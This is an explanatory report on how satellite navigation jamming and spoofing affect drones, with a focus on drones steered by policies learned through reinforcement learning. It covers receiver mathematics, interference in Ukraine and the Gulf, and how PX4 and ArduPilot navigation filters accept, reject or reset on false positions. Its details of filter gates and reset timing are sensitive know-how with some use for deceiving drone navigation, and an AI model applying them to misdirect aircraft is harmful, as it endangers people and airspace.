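# Satellite navigation jamming and spoofing as a cause of failure in learned drone navigation and coordination

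## Satellite positioning, interference and learned flight policies

Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) are constellations of satellites whose radio signals let a receiver compute its position and the time. The four with worldwide coverage are the American GPS, the European Galileo, the Russian GLONASS and the Chinese BeiDou. Drones that fly outdoors usually get their position from these systems, and often the time as well. Jamming and spoofing are two kinds of deliberate interference with GNSS. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals with radio noise, so the receiver cannot compute a position. Spoofing transmits false satellite signals, which make the receiver compute a wrong position or time.

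Jamming and spoofing are now common. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), guidance from an association of air traffic control providers, cites a count by the aviation group OPSGROUP of about 300 incidents a day worldwide in January 2024 and more than 3,000 a day that August. Those figures come from civil aviation, where a crew sits in the cockpit, whereas a drone may have nobody watching. In much recent research, the drone is steered by a policy trained in simulation. A policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns the drone's observations into flight commands. How it responds to a missing or false position depends on how that position reaches it, starting at the receiver.

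### Four satellites, four unknowns

A receiver measures how long a signal took to arrive. Navipedia's *An intuitive approach to the GNSS positioning* (2011) explains the idea with a lighthouse that sounds a signal every ten minutes. A ship's crew, whose clock agrees with the lighthouse's, hears the signal 20 seconds after it was sent. Sound travels at about 340 metres a second, so the ship is somewhere on a circle with a radius of 6.8 kilometres around the lighthouse. A second lighthouse narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third lighthouse, or a rough idea of where the ship is, shows which point is correct.

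If a receiver's clock is off, every distance it measures to a satellite is wrong by the same amount, which is 300 metres for each microsecond of error. Satellites carry atomic clocks, but receivers use cheap quartz ones. Navipedia puts the stability of the quartz clocks at about one part in 10⁹, against one part in 10¹³ or better for the satellite clocks. The receiver therefore treats its clock error as one more unknown and solves for it together with its position.

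Sanz Subirana, Juan Zornoza and Hernández-Pajares (2011), in *Code Based Positioning (SPS)*, give the full equation for one satellite. With the smaller terms gathered into one, it reads:

R = ρ + c(δt − δs) + e

Here R is the pseudorange, the measured travel time multiplied by the speed of light. It is "pseudo" because clock errors contaminate it. The true distance from satellite to receiver is ρ, and c is the speed of light. The receiver's clock offset is δt, and δs is the satellite's own, which the satellite broadcasts so that receivers can correct for it. The last term, e, holds the rest: delays in the atmosphere and in the satellite's electronics, reflections off nearby surfaces, and noise. The receiver's coordinates (x, y, z) sit inside the distance:

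ρ = √((X − x)² + (Y − y)² + (Z − z)²)

where X, Y and Z are the satellite's coordinates, which the receiver computes from the broadcast message. That leaves x, y, z and δt unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. To solve the equations it starts from a guess, replaces the square root with a straight-line approximation around that guess, solves, moves the guess and repeats. A few rounds usually suffice, even from a first guess at the centre of the Earth. With more than four satellites the receiver takes the least-squares fit.

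The receiver has no separate measurement of ρ, so it computes the position and clock offset that best fit the pseudoranges, even when false signals have altered them. A delay common to all satellites has the same effect on the pseudoranges as a clock error, so it changes the estimate of δt but not the computed position. Delays that differ between satellites change the computed position.

### Why the signals are easy to drown out

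A navigation satellite transmits at about 30 watts. *GNSS compared to terrestrial signals*, a set of slides from the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), compares receiving its signal to looking for a light bulb 23,000 kilometres away. Over that distance the signal weakens by a factor of about 10¹⁸, while the signal from a mobile phone mast one kilometre away weakens by only 10⁹ and so arrives more than a billion times stronger. The US government's *2020 SPS performance standard* (2020) sets a minimum received power for the basic civil GPS signal of −158.5 decibels relative to one watt, or roughly 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts. The survey *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Threats in UAV Navigation* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is far below thermal noise, the random electrical noise in any receiver.

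A receiver can detect a satellite's signal only because it has the signal's pattern in memory. Each GPS satellite repeats its own code, 1,023 elements long, every thousandth of a second. The receiver generates a copy, shifts it in time until it lines up with the incoming signal, and adds up the match over many repetitions, so that the code accumulates and the noise averages out. The size of the shift gives the travel time. This method allows an antenna small enough for a phone, as ESA's *NAVISP projects target satnav interference* explains, but it also leaves the signals easy to overlay or disturb.

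With enough added noise in the band, the match no longer stands out and the receiver loses the satellite. According to Zeng and colleagues, strong jamming also saturates the receiver's input stage, which can turn down its gain only so far. Weaker jamming leaves the position available but less precise.

Spoofing exploits the civil GPS signal's lack of authentication and encryption. Most devices accept whatever signals they receive, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) briefing *GPS Interference*. Because false signals have the right format, they can cause problems at much lower power than noise, according to CANSO. The FAA's definition, reprinted in RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), adds that a receiver may track the false signals "in combination with or instead of the intended signals". Authentication helps to a degree, and ESA's *Navigating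 through interference at Jammertest* (2025) lists it among the improvements under way for Galileo. The same article describes meaconing, in which someone records real signals and rebroadcasts them late, so the content is authentic and only the timing is false.

### Four inputs a drone may get

For the software downstream, the kind of transmitter matters less than what comes out of the receiver.

Jamming usually leaves the receiver with no position, which is an obvious failure. "Under a jamming attack, all our systems go black," a Norwegian air ambulance pilot told ESA. CANSO reports that aircraft systems generally detect jamming and often alert the crew. A drone's software can also respond to the loss by switching to other sensors or landing, if it has been programmed or trained to do so.

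A drone may get a position that is suddenly wrong. Stephens (2025), in *GPS*, reports that a monitoring tool picked up more than 20 aircraft over Europe that abruptly gave their position as Peru. No vehicle can move that far so quickly, so a simple software check can catch the jump if the designers included one. But CANSO warns that current avionics do not automatically detect spoofing or give crews a specific alert for it.

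Gradual spoofing starts near the true position and slowly moves the reported one away, so no single reading looks wrong. According to CANSO, crews may not notice at first as the aircraft "subtly drifts or turns off course". If a pilot comes out of cloud and the runway is not where the display shows it, the pilot can disregard the display. An unattended drone can reject the false position only if it carries another source of position and software that compares the two.

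The fourth input is false time, which can occur with or without a false position. On airliners, the aircraft's clock timestamps the text messages between pilots and controllers. When spoofing corrupted that clock, the timestamps no longer matched the time on the ground systems, and those systems cut the connection. Drones that share data face a related problem, since a neighbour's position is of little use to a drone unless it also has the time at which that position was correct.

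Some aircraft systems do not fully recover from interference after the aircraft leaves the affected area, so they may continue to use a false position or time.

### What a policy is and how it learns

A policy is a function that takes the current situation and returns an action. Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, write a policy π as π(s) = a, where s is the state and a is the action. If the policy is a neural network, it contains many adjustable numbers, and training means finding good values for them.

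Reinforcement learning does this by trial and error. A simulator places a virtual drone somewhere. The policy outputs an action, the simulator computes where the drone ends up, and a formula written by the researchers assigns a reward, for instance positive for progress towards the goal and negative for a collision. Then the next step begins. The quantity to maximise is the total

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

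in which r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, normally a number slightly below one, makes later rewards count for less. After a batch of flights the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions which led to a high total become more likely. Simulation suits this because the early flights are mostly crashes, and because one computer can run many virtual drones in parallel. Researchers then copy the finished network onto the real aircraft.

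A simulator has the true state of everything in it, while a real drone has only its observation, the numbers or images that the policy receives at each step. Some training methods deliberately use this difference. In *Communication-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative UAV Deployment*, Fan, Shan and colleagues (2026) train a group of relay drones with a second network, the critic, which uses the global state to evaluate the policy's actions during training. The drones fly without the critic, and each runs the shared policy on its local observation and messages from its neighbours.

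*QuadSwarm* (2023), a simulator for groups of small four-rotor drones, gives each drone a typical observation: its position relative to its goal, its velocity, orientation and rate of rotation, and the relative positions and velocities of its K nearest neighbours, where K is a setting. Policies for flight among obstacles add an image of what lies ahead. Jung and colleagues describe a design, which they say most recent work shares, in which the network receives a depth image (the distance to whatever each pixel shows) and the distance and direction of the goal. Other designs use absolute coordinates. In *Shared Backbone PPO for Multi-UAV Communication Coverage with Connection Preservation* (2026), each drone's observation includes its own position, as a 20-digit binary code for each axis, and the positions of nearby drones.

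Outdoors, these entries come from different sources. A depth camera or a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, detects obstacles without satellites. The drone computes the distance to the goal by subtracting its estimate of its own position from the stored goal coordinates. If that estimate relies on satellite navigation, a spoofed signal falsifies the goal entry but not the depth image. Neighbours may compute their positions from their own receivers and send them by radio, in which case each relative position is the difference between two estimates that can both be wrong.

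### Distribution shift

A policy learns to handle the inputs it receives in training. Its performance can fall without warning under distribution shift, when the inputs in use differ from those in training.

In *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) kept the follower drones' position coordinates out of the policy's input. Each drone computes these coordinates from lidar and inertial sensors, using a map it builds as it flies. The researchers argue that a policy with access to the coordinates could learn to associate particular ones with particular manoeuvres, because an obstacle happened to be there during training. In a new forest or building, the same coordinates would refer to a different place, and the manoeuvre would be wrong. Information about velocity, orientation, neighbours and obstacles has the same meaning wherever the drone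 flies.

Researchers commonly add random noise to simulated observations, scaled to the errors they expect, so that the learned policy copes better with real sensors. In *QuadSwarm* the position noise is at most 0.005, or five millimetres if the unit is the metre. That may approximate the error of a good indoor tracking system, but it does not prepare a policy for a position that is wrong by hundreds of metres.

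A false position can produce inputs that fall within the training distribution. If a policy is wrongly told that the goal is 40 metres to the north, it can respond exactly as it did in training and fly the wrong way. A combination of inputs is more likely to be unfamiliar, such as a depth image of one place alongside a goal direction computed for another. Broader training may help with unfamiliar inputs, but it cannot by itself enable a policy to detect that a familiar-looking input is false.

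### From the signal to the formation

The navigation filter sits between the antenna and the policy. This software combines satellite readings with those from other sensors into one estimate of position, velocity and attitude. The whole path has six links.

| Link | What it passes on | Learned or conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Codes, satellite positions, time | Radio transmission |
| Receiver | Position, velocity and time | Conventional |
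| Navigation filter | One combined estimate of the drone's motion | Conventional |
| Policy | A desired velocity, or motor thrusts | Learned |
| Motor commands | The thrust of each rotor | Usually conventional |
| Neighbours | Broadcast positions, which enter other drones' observations | Conventional radio link, often feeding a learned policy |

Most fielded drones that use learning combine learned and conventional software. Jung and colleagues pair a learned policy with PX4, an autopilot that they call the most widely used in research and industry. PX4's filter estimates the position, the policy turns that estimate and a depth image into a desired velocity, and conventional control software carries out the velocity command. Other systems divide the work differently. In *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the network sets the motor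 thrusts directly, without a conventional controller. In the five-drone swarm of Choi and colleagues, only the followers' policy is learned. Conventional software estimates each drone's motion and tracks its neighbours, and the leader follows stored waypoints with an ordinary planner.

Unusually, that swarm flew without satellite positioning or radio messages between drones. Choi and colleagues contrast it with earlier outdoor flocks, which relied on GNSS for position and on wireless links to share it. In those flocks, drones use the positions that others report, so a false position that gets through one drone's receiver and filter can alter the flight of another drone whose own receiver is working properly.

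## Interference met by drones in Ukraine and the Middle East

Many small drones at the front in Ukraine carry no satellite receiver. Schwennesen's *Eyewitness to war* describes a January 2026 visit to a workshop where engineers of a Ukrainian strike unit assemble drones. The engineers assume that satellite navigation will fail over the battlefield, so they often leave it out of short-range attack drones, whose pilots navigate by their knowledge of the landscape. Larger drones keep the receiver and add other aids, such as radio beacons on the ground or antennas that filter out interference. GNSS interference is therefore mainly a problem for larger and long-range drones.

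### Russian interference at the front and around protected sites

In spring 2023 Russia had about one major electronic warfare system for every 10 kilometres of front, usually some 7 kilometres behind the line. Electronic warfare is the military use of radio signals to disrupt, deceive or intercept an opponent's equipment. The estimate comes from *Meatgrinder* (Watling and Reynolds, 2023), a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, based mostly on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and staff officers. Russian crews aimed these systems mainly at drones and showed little interest in coordinating them with other activity. Platoons also had smaller devices, usually directional jammers and equipment for hijacking drones. Russia also interfered extensively with navigation across the battle area to protect its own forces.

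Russia also interferes with satellite signals far from the front. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare specialist at RUSI, told Stephens that Russia has built very large jamming units around St Petersburg and Kaliningrad, and that their signals reach far out over the Baltic. Spoofing around protected places has gone on for years. Near the Kremlin, drivers' navigation devices may show them at a Moscow airport, and warships in the Black Sea have appeared to be many kilometres inland, according to VTM's *Ukrajina podvrhuje ruským dronům falešné informace o poloze*, a Czech retelling of a 2024 *New Scientist* article.

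### Noise or false signals

Observers seem to disagree about whether Russia relies more on jamming or spoofing. Schwennesen's team found Russian electronic warfare "far more effective" at broadband noise than at systematic spoofing. In an interview with Stephens published in December 2025, Withington said that Russia "used to jam things through sheer power" and has since shifted to spoofing.

Schwennesen and Withington disagree mostly because they are talking about different radio signals. Schwennesen means the links pilots use to control their drones, which are hard to imitate because they hop between frequencies and Ukrainian engineers keep modifying them. Withington means GNSS, whose civil signals are easier to imitate. It is plausible that Russia both jams control links and spoofs satellite signals.

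It is still unclear how often drones meet each kind of GNSS interference. Withington's statement is one expert's judgement, made in Ukraine, and he gives no counts. The Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026) mentions both GPS spoofing and jamming by Russia in connection with one incident. A drone that depends on GNSS therefore has to cope with both, and designers have no reliable ratio of jamming to spoofing to train or test against.

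### The figure of 10,000 drones lost a month

Writers often cite a Ukrainian loss of 10,000 drones a month as a measure of what Russian jamming can do. Watling and Reynolds published the figure in May 2023 and attribute it in a footnote to three interviews. UAS Vision says these were with unnamed Ukrainian officers in April and May of that year, so the figure is an estimate for spring 2023.

Watling and Reynolds' figure of 10,000 Ukrainian drones lost per month covers losses from all causes, so it would include drones that were brought down by gunfire, crashed, or lost their control link. In the body of the report, they write that navigational interference "is contributing to" the loss rate, but they do not say how much. The report's summary leaves out the word "contributing" and gives the number directly after two sentences on Russian electronic warfare. Some press accounts then treated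 the total as a count of drones lost to jamming. Task & Purpose's *Ukraine is losing 10,000 drones per month*, for instance, attributes all the losses to electronic warfare and counter-drone weapons. UAS Vision adds that the report does not break the losses down by model.

The 2023 figure of 10,000 drones lost a month is also out of date. By November 2025 Ukraine was using about 9,000 drones on an average day, according to The National's *West poorly equipped for future drone wars* (2025), so the monthly loss in 2023 equals little more than one day's use. The Polish research centre OSW (2025) gives a figure of about 2.2 million unmanned aircraft for 2024 in its account of Ukraine's drone industry. Many of these are attack drones that operators don't expect to recover, so losses are a poor measure of interference, and the 10,000 figure can't be used to work out how many drones GNSS interference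 brought down in 2023 or brings down now.

### Ukraine's spoofing of long-range drones

Ukraine uses the same methods against Russian drones and missiles. Its main target among drones is the Shahed-136, an Iranian-designed attack drone that flies to stored coordinates and explodes there; the Russian version is called Geran-2. The Shahed combines satellite positions with inertial navigation, which calculates movement from measured accelerations and so accumulates error. Without satellites, it strays about 5 kilometres for every 100 it flies, according to Kyiv Post's *Pokrova Electronic Warfare System*, which relies on staff members familiar with such equipment. Infostart's *Az egész világ irigykedhet Ukrajna filléres „vaskupolájára* (2026) gives up to 2 kilometres per 100 for Russian drones and missiles in general. Over 300 kilometres, these rates give errors of about 15 and up to 6 kilometres.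 An error of either size would make a Shahed miss, since its warhead of at most 50 kilograms has to explode close to the target.

General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, disclosed a nationwide scheme called Pokrova in a November 2023 essay. *New Scientist* reported on it in February 2024. As quoted in RNTF's *Ukraine will spoof GPS across the country to stop Russian drones* (2024), the essay describes spoofing and suppressing satellite navigation along the whole line of contact and in most parts of Ukraine. Officials have released few other details. In *Pokrova EW system, which successfully neutralizes Shaheds, has been launched in Ukraine*, Militarnyi infers that the name covers a network of systems, because keeping a drone off course requires constant interference along its route.

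Early evidence that Pokrova worked was indirect. After seven Shaheds attacked one night in January 2024, the Ukrainian military announced that mobile teams had destroyed four and that the other three "did not reach their targets". VTM takes that wording as a possible sign of spoofing. Air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat said people were finding Shaheds in fields, but he spoke of suppressed navigation, which fits jamming equally well.

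The company Cascade Systems and a Ukrainian military unit called Night Watch began developing Lima, an electronic warfare system, in 2022. Early versions only jammed signals, and the developers later added the ability to send false coordinates, according to UA.NEWS's *Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Unit "Lima" Jams GPS Signals*, which retells a *New York Times* report of November 2026. An advanced version, Lima Quant, has surrounded Kyiv since August 2025. Infostart puts total deliveries at more than 400 units.

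In Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Bets on Low-Cost EW 'Lima' to Spoof Russian Drones*, a Night Watch commander who goes by "Alchemist" said the Lima electronic warfare system can shift a receiver's reported position by several kilometres or replace it with a place on another continent, usually Lima in Peru. It can also create zones where drones have no satellite navigation. A large city needs between 30 and 100 units, so one drone may pass through the range of many transmitters on its way in.

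Night Watch chose Peru as a distinctive false location because, while defending the Danube port of Reni, it had to show that its own equipment was causing the Shaheds' errors, according to Trench Art's *Ukrainians Built a Jammer That Tells Russian Drones They're In Peru*. A drone can reject a jump to Peru with a simple speed check, but it then has no satellite position and drifts as if it were jammed. It is more likely to act on a shift of a few kilometres, because the false position is still plausible.

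Errors on civilian devices show that receivers accept the false position. In November 2026 two *New York Times* reporters were following a company car to some of the antennas when its navigation system placed it in Peru, 7,628 miles (about 12,300 kilometres) away. RNTF's *This Defense Makes Drones (and GPS) Think They’re in Peru* (2026) reproduces the opening of their article. Fitness watches and taxi apps in Ukraine have made similar errors, sometimes showing a location in Belarus or the Democratic Republic of the Congo. These cases do not show how many drones Lima deceives, because a phone is an easier target than a Russian drone with a protected antenna.

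Figures for drones come from the developers and the unit. Cascade Systems claims that Lima diverted more than 10,000 drones in the first three months of 2026. TechRadar's *No bullets, no interceptors* notes that the *New York Times* visited the operators and could not confirm the claim. The same people make bolder claims about ballistic missiles breaking up in flight. EurAsian Times quotes the Ukraine-based journalist Dylan Malyasov, who objects that electronic warfare disrupts guidance and cannot physically break a missile apart. His objection is about missiles, not drones, but it is a reason not to accept the developers' counts without outside confirmation.

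### What false timing does

Much GNSS spoofing confuses drones by sending false signals with "incorrect timing information", Withington told *New Scientist* in a passage that appears in RUSI's *Ukraine will spoof GPS across the country to stop Russian drones*. Such signals can falsify a receiver's position, its clock or both. Timing errors of about ten microseconds are enough to move the position by a few kilometres if they differ between satellites, while an error common to all satellites falsifies only the clock.

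According to C-UAS Hub's *Ukrainian electronic warfare is disrupting civilian smartphones*, the time shown on Ukrainians' phones sometimes changes by itself during air raid alarms, and the Ukrainian General Staff has warned the public that measures against Russian drones are the cause. A change that people notice on a phone screen is probably a minute or more, which is millions of times larger than the timing errors that shift a position by a few kilometres.

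It is unknown whether the clocks of Russian drones change by as much. A Shahed flying alone towards fixed coordinates may have little use for the time of day, but equipment that compares measurements from several places depends on it. Stephens reports that GPS interference disrupted Ukrainian high-voltage substations early in the war because power grids use satellite time to put their measurements in order. Drones that exchange positions need a shared clock for the same reason.

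### Drones that crossed borders

During 2026 some Ukrainian drones strayed into the Baltic states and Finland. Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026) reports that Ukraine was launching drones at oil refineries in the St Petersburg region almost daily. In March one of the stray drones hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power station, 2 kilometres from the Russian border, according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO shot down drone over Latvia. Russia’s electronic warfare sent it there*. On 29 March two more crossed into south-eastern Finland and crashed, and Finnish authorities identified at least one as Ukrainian. A Romanian F-16 shot down a drone over Estonia on 19 May, and a French jet shot down another over Latvia on 8 June.

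Nearly every official who has commented blames Russian interference, but few mention spoofing. The Estonian Defence Forces do, describing heavy electronic warfare on 19 May, "including GPS spoofing and jamming". *Russia is redirecting Ukrainian drones into NATO airspace*, an article by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that Latvian authorities attributed the June case to Russian "electromagnetic warfare".

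Several ministers allege that Russia is redirecting the drones on purpose. Euromaidan Press' *Kyiv accuses Russia of redirecting drones into Finland and Baltics* (2026) reports that Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said his country had intelligence that Russia was doing so to stage propaganda. Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, used the word "deliberately", according to the Daily Herald.

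*Baltic drone incidents and Russian narratives*, published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, offers a simpler account that does not require a plan to steer drones into NATO territory. Ukraine has launched hundreds of long-range drones towards north-western Russia, and relatively few have strayed. Russia lacks enough conventional air defence to stop them all, so it relies heavily on jamming and spoofing, and some drones drift across a border as a side effect. Jamming alone may be enough to cause this. At the drift rates given for Russian weapons, a drone that flew 500 kilometres without satellite navigation would be 10 to 25 kilometres off its route, enough to cross a nearby border. Ukrainian drones may carry better inertial sensors, in which case the drift would be smaller.

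Ukraine also has a motive to blame Russia, since it has had to apologise to its allies for the incidents. The claim of intent may still be correct, but Sybiha's intelligence is not public. A recovered drone's navigation log could at least show whether the drone had lost its satellite position or received a false one.

### The Gulf in 2026 and earlier Israeli spoofing

The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026, and interference spread across the Persian Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz. The best record of it comes from ships, which broadcast their GNSS positions through the automatic identification system (AIS). Windward, a maritime data company, counted more than 1,100 affected ships within 24 hours, some of which broadcast positions at airports or at a nuclear power plant. According to The Maritime Executive's *Constant GPS jamming disrupts navigation in Strait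 of Hormuz* (2025), jamming had already affected about 1,600 vessels there during the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, and it continued after the ceasefire.

Some of the false positions moved. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) describes stationary ships that appeared to travel in circles, and Schuler's *Electronic Fog of War* (2026) describes others off the United Arab Emirates that appeared to sail in straight lines towards the strait. BIMCO's *Industry Guidance on the Safe Management of Vessel Transit* (2026) warns that attackers have also broadcast fake AIS messages to make ships change course. A false ship on a screen therefore does not prove that any satellite receiver was wrong.

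Both sides in the Gulf jam and spoof partly to shield themselves from unmanned attack, according to Lloyd's List, which quotes an expert named Faragher as saying that neighbouring countries "have turned on their drone defences". In UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference*, Todd Humphreys, who works on satellite navigation at the University of Texas, suggests that Gulf states may be interfering with signals along their own shores to redirect Iranian Shaheds, "just like Israel did". RNTF likewise referred in early 2024 to Israel's "extensive jamming and spoofing". Drones were therefore probably the intended target in both the Gulf and Israel, but these remarks do not document any diverted drone or the size of the navigation error.

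The ship data show that strong interference covered a wide area, and a drone there would have received the same signals. The drone's exposure could be greater than a ship's, because at altitude it has a direct line to distant transmitters that lie below a ship's horizon. Airliners fly higher still, and Gaur's *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns* cites a UN Institute for Disarmament Research estimate that spoofing in civil aviation rose by 500 per cent between January and August 2024. The estimate does not include a rate for drones.

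### Errors at the drone's input

The practices in Ukraine and the Gulf can produce six kinds of input error. "Unknown" means that no reliable figure has been published.

| Input error | Size | Duration | Drones hit at once | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No satellite position | No reading; inertial drift of roughly 2 to 5 km per 100 km flown | While the drone is in the jammed area; time per flight unknown | Potentially all in range; number unknown | Drones in Ukraine; drift rates from Kyiv Post and Infostart |
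| Position shifted nearby | Several kilometres | Unknown; Ukraine does not interfere round the clock | Unknown, as is whether all receive the same shift | Statement by Lima's operators |
| Position in a distant place | About 12,300 km for Peru | Unknown | Potentially all in range, all reporting one place; number unknown | Statement by Lima's operators; phones, watches and cars |
| Moving false position | Circles or straight lines; distance unknown | Unknown | Unknown; many ships at once | Ships in the Gulf |
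| Gradual spoofing | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Withington's general description of subtle spoofing; no measured drone case |
| False time | Unknown for drones; visible on phone screens | During air raid alarms for phones; unknown for drones | Unknown | Phones in Ukraine |

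## How the navigation filter passes on a bad signal

The navigation filter on most drones is an extended Kalman filter. It can bridge a short gap in the satellite signal and reject an obviously wrong position, but it can also accept a false position and report as low an error estimate for it as for a true one. The public documentation for PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used open-source autopilots, describes what their filters do in each case.

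### Predict, compare, correct

The filter keeps a list of numbers called the state. According to PX4's documentation, the state in its filter includes the drone's orientation, velocity and position, the constant errors (biases) of its gyroscopes and accelerometers, the local magnetic field and the wind. The filter also keeps a covariance matrix, P, which records how uncertain each number is and how the errors in different numbers are related.

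The filter first predicts the drone's current position, velocity and orientation from its last state and new sensor readings. Gyroscopes measure rotation and accelerometers measure acceleration, at least 100 times a second on PX4. Small sensor errors accumulate, so the uncertainty in P grows.

When a satellite reading z arrives, the filter works out what reading its prediction would imply, written h(x̂⁻), where x̂⁻ is the predicted state. OpenIMU's *Innovation / Measurement Error* defines the innovation ν as the difference:

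ν = z − h(x̂⁻)

The filter then corrects the state by a fraction of the innovation:

x̂⁺ = x̂⁻ + Kν

K is the Kalman gain, which sets how far the reading moves the estimate:

K = PHᵀS⁻¹, where S = HPHᵀ + R

R is the filter's assumed error variance for the satellite reading, and S is its predicted variance for the innovation. The filter is called "extended" because it uses H, a straight-line approximation of h.

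In one dimension, S is P + R and K is P/S. Suppose the filter predicts that a drone is 100 metres along a road, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the receiver reports 103 metres, with a standard deviation of 2 metres. Then P is 1, R is 4 and K is 0.2. The new estimate is 100 + 0.2 × 3 = 100.6 metres. Its variance falls to (1 − K)P = 0.8, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.9 metres.

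ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning* explains that the filter can use GPS positions to correct velocity, angles and gyroscope bias as well as position, because its covariance matrix, P, records how the errors in these estimates are related. If the GPS position is false, the same mechanism spreads the error into all of these estimates.

False time is probably less of a problem at this stage. According to PX4's *EstimatorAidSource2d (UORB message)*, PX4 timestamps sensor data with the time since the autopilot started, so a wrong date from the satellites won't necessarily put the readings in the wrong order.

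### The innovation gate

Before using a reading, the filter checks whether the innovation is plausible. PX4 sets the limit, or gate, as a number of standard deviations, g. It rejects a reading when the test ratio exceeds 1, as Jung and colleagues note. For a single measurement the ratio is

test ratio = ν² / (g²S)

PX4's documentation describes this ratio in two ways. The message definition calls it the "normalized innovation squared", which matches the formula. The user guide calls it the ratio of the innovation to the test limit, which would be the square root of the formula. Both versions reach 1 at the same innovation, so the filter would reject the same readings under either one. Below 1 the values differ. For example, an innovation at half the limit gives 0.25 in the squared version and 0.5 in the other.

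In the road example, S is 5. If the gate is three standard deviations, the 3-metre innovation gives a test ratio of 9/(9 × 5) = 0.2, and the filter would reject any reading more than about 6.7 metres from its prediction. Ratios below 0.3 are typical in flight with good sensors, according to ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*.

The gate can only compare a reading with the filter's own prediction. PX4 also runs quality checks before it starts using satellite data. By default it requires at least six satellites, a horizontal error below 3 metres and a speed error below 0.5 metres a second, over ten seconds. The receiver computes much of this information from whatever signals it is tracking, so good values show only that the signals agree with one another, not that they came from satellites.

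### Jamming and inertial drift

When jamming removes the satellite position, the filter keeps predicting without corrections. An accelerometer bias b that the filter has not corrected produces a velocity error of bt after t seconds. The position error is

½bt²

After 60 seconds, a bias of 0.05 m/s² produces a position error of ½ × 0.05 × 60² = 90 metres and a velocity error of 3 metres a second.

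| Time without satellites | Position error at 0.05 m/s² | Position error at 0.005 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2.5 m | 0.25 m |
| 30 seconds | 22.5 m | 2.25 m |
| 60 seconds | 90 m | 9 m |
| 5 minutes | 2,250 m | 225 m |

The second column of errors is included because the filter estimates accelerometer bias while satellite signals are available, so only the bias it has missed causes drift. Orientation errors also cause drift. An accelerometer senses gravity as well as motion, and the filter uses its estimate of the drone's tilt to separate the two. A tilt error of 0.3 degrees leaves about 0.05 m/s² of gravity in the result, which the filter treats as motion.

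The reported drift rates for Russian weapons, 2 to 5 kilometres per 100 kilometres flown, imply much smaller errors. At 50 metres a second, a weapon takes 2,000 seconds to fly 100 kilometres, and a constant acceleration error of 0.001 to 0.0025 m/s² would produce that drift. An uncorrected error of 0.05 m/s² would produce a drift of 100 kilometres. Either the weapons' inertial sensors are far better than those in this example or another measurement, such as airspeed, limits the drift. Zeng and colleagues say that inertial navigation can support a drone only for short periods.

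What happens after a drone loses the satellite signal also depends on software settings. PX4's *Using the ECL EKF*, the guide for an earlier version, describes a simulated flight in which the receiver lost its signal after 73 seconds. Ten seconds later, the filter switched to a static mode that uses the last known position. This stops the position estimate from diverging, but the estimate is wrong if the drone is still moving. Under PX4's current default, losing the satellites with no other source of position can trigger a failsafe that stops the mission and switches to a flight mode that needs no global position, according to PX4's *GNSS-Degraded & Denied Flight ("Dead-Reckoning" Mode)*. A policy that steers by velocity commands may then no longer control the drone.

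The filter's uncertainty estimate grows during an outage, so other software can detect that the position is becoming unreliable. This also widens the gate, because S includes P. A wider gate helps the filter accept genuine readings again after its estimate has drifted, but makes it less able to reject false ones.

Weak jamming adds random error to the position, as Zeng and colleagues explain, while spoofing adds a systematic bias. A Kalman filter is good at averaging out random errors, but its equations assume that errors centre on zero, and averaging more readings does not remove a bias they all share.

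### A sudden jump and the reset

If a drone's satellite position suddenly moves by several kilometres, the innovation is far outside the gate and the filter rejects the reading. The drone then navigates as if its satellite signal were jammed.

However, rejecting satellite data indefinitely is also risky. A large innovation shows that the reading and the prediction disagree, but not which one is wrong. A faulty compass or a vibrating accelerometer can push the prediction away from a correct satellite position, and if the filter kept rejecting that position, its estimate would drift further. Designers have therefore usually made the filter accept the satellite data eventually.

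According to ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, the filter resets its position and velocity to the satellite values if it disagrees with them for long enough, usually about seven seconds. One setting clips large innovations to the edge of the gate instead of rejecting them, so the filter moves part of the way towards a bad reading. This can prevent a loss of navigation when poor sensors cause false rejections, but according to the documentation it also makes the filter more susceptible to GPS errors.

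ArduPilot has a separate failsafe that can act before the reset. It monitors how far the compass, position and velocity readings differ from the filter's estimates. If two of the three differences exceed a threshold for one second, a drone flying autonomously with GPS switches to landing by default. In a log ArduPilot published from a real flight, interference, probably from a radio tower, produced false positions and velocities. The drone switched to landing soon after both differences had crossed the threshold. Landing may be a poor outcome over water or enemy territory, but it stops the policy from acting on the false position.

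In PX4's default automatic mode, the filter resets its horizontal position to the satellite position if it is using no other source of horizontal position. The newer dead-reckoning mode stops using satellite data that looks unreliable and avoids a reset as long as another source of position or velocity is working, such as a camera that measures movement over the ground. PX4 labels this mode experimental, with limited real-world testing, and warns that the drone may move jerkily when satellite data returns if the estimate has drifted.

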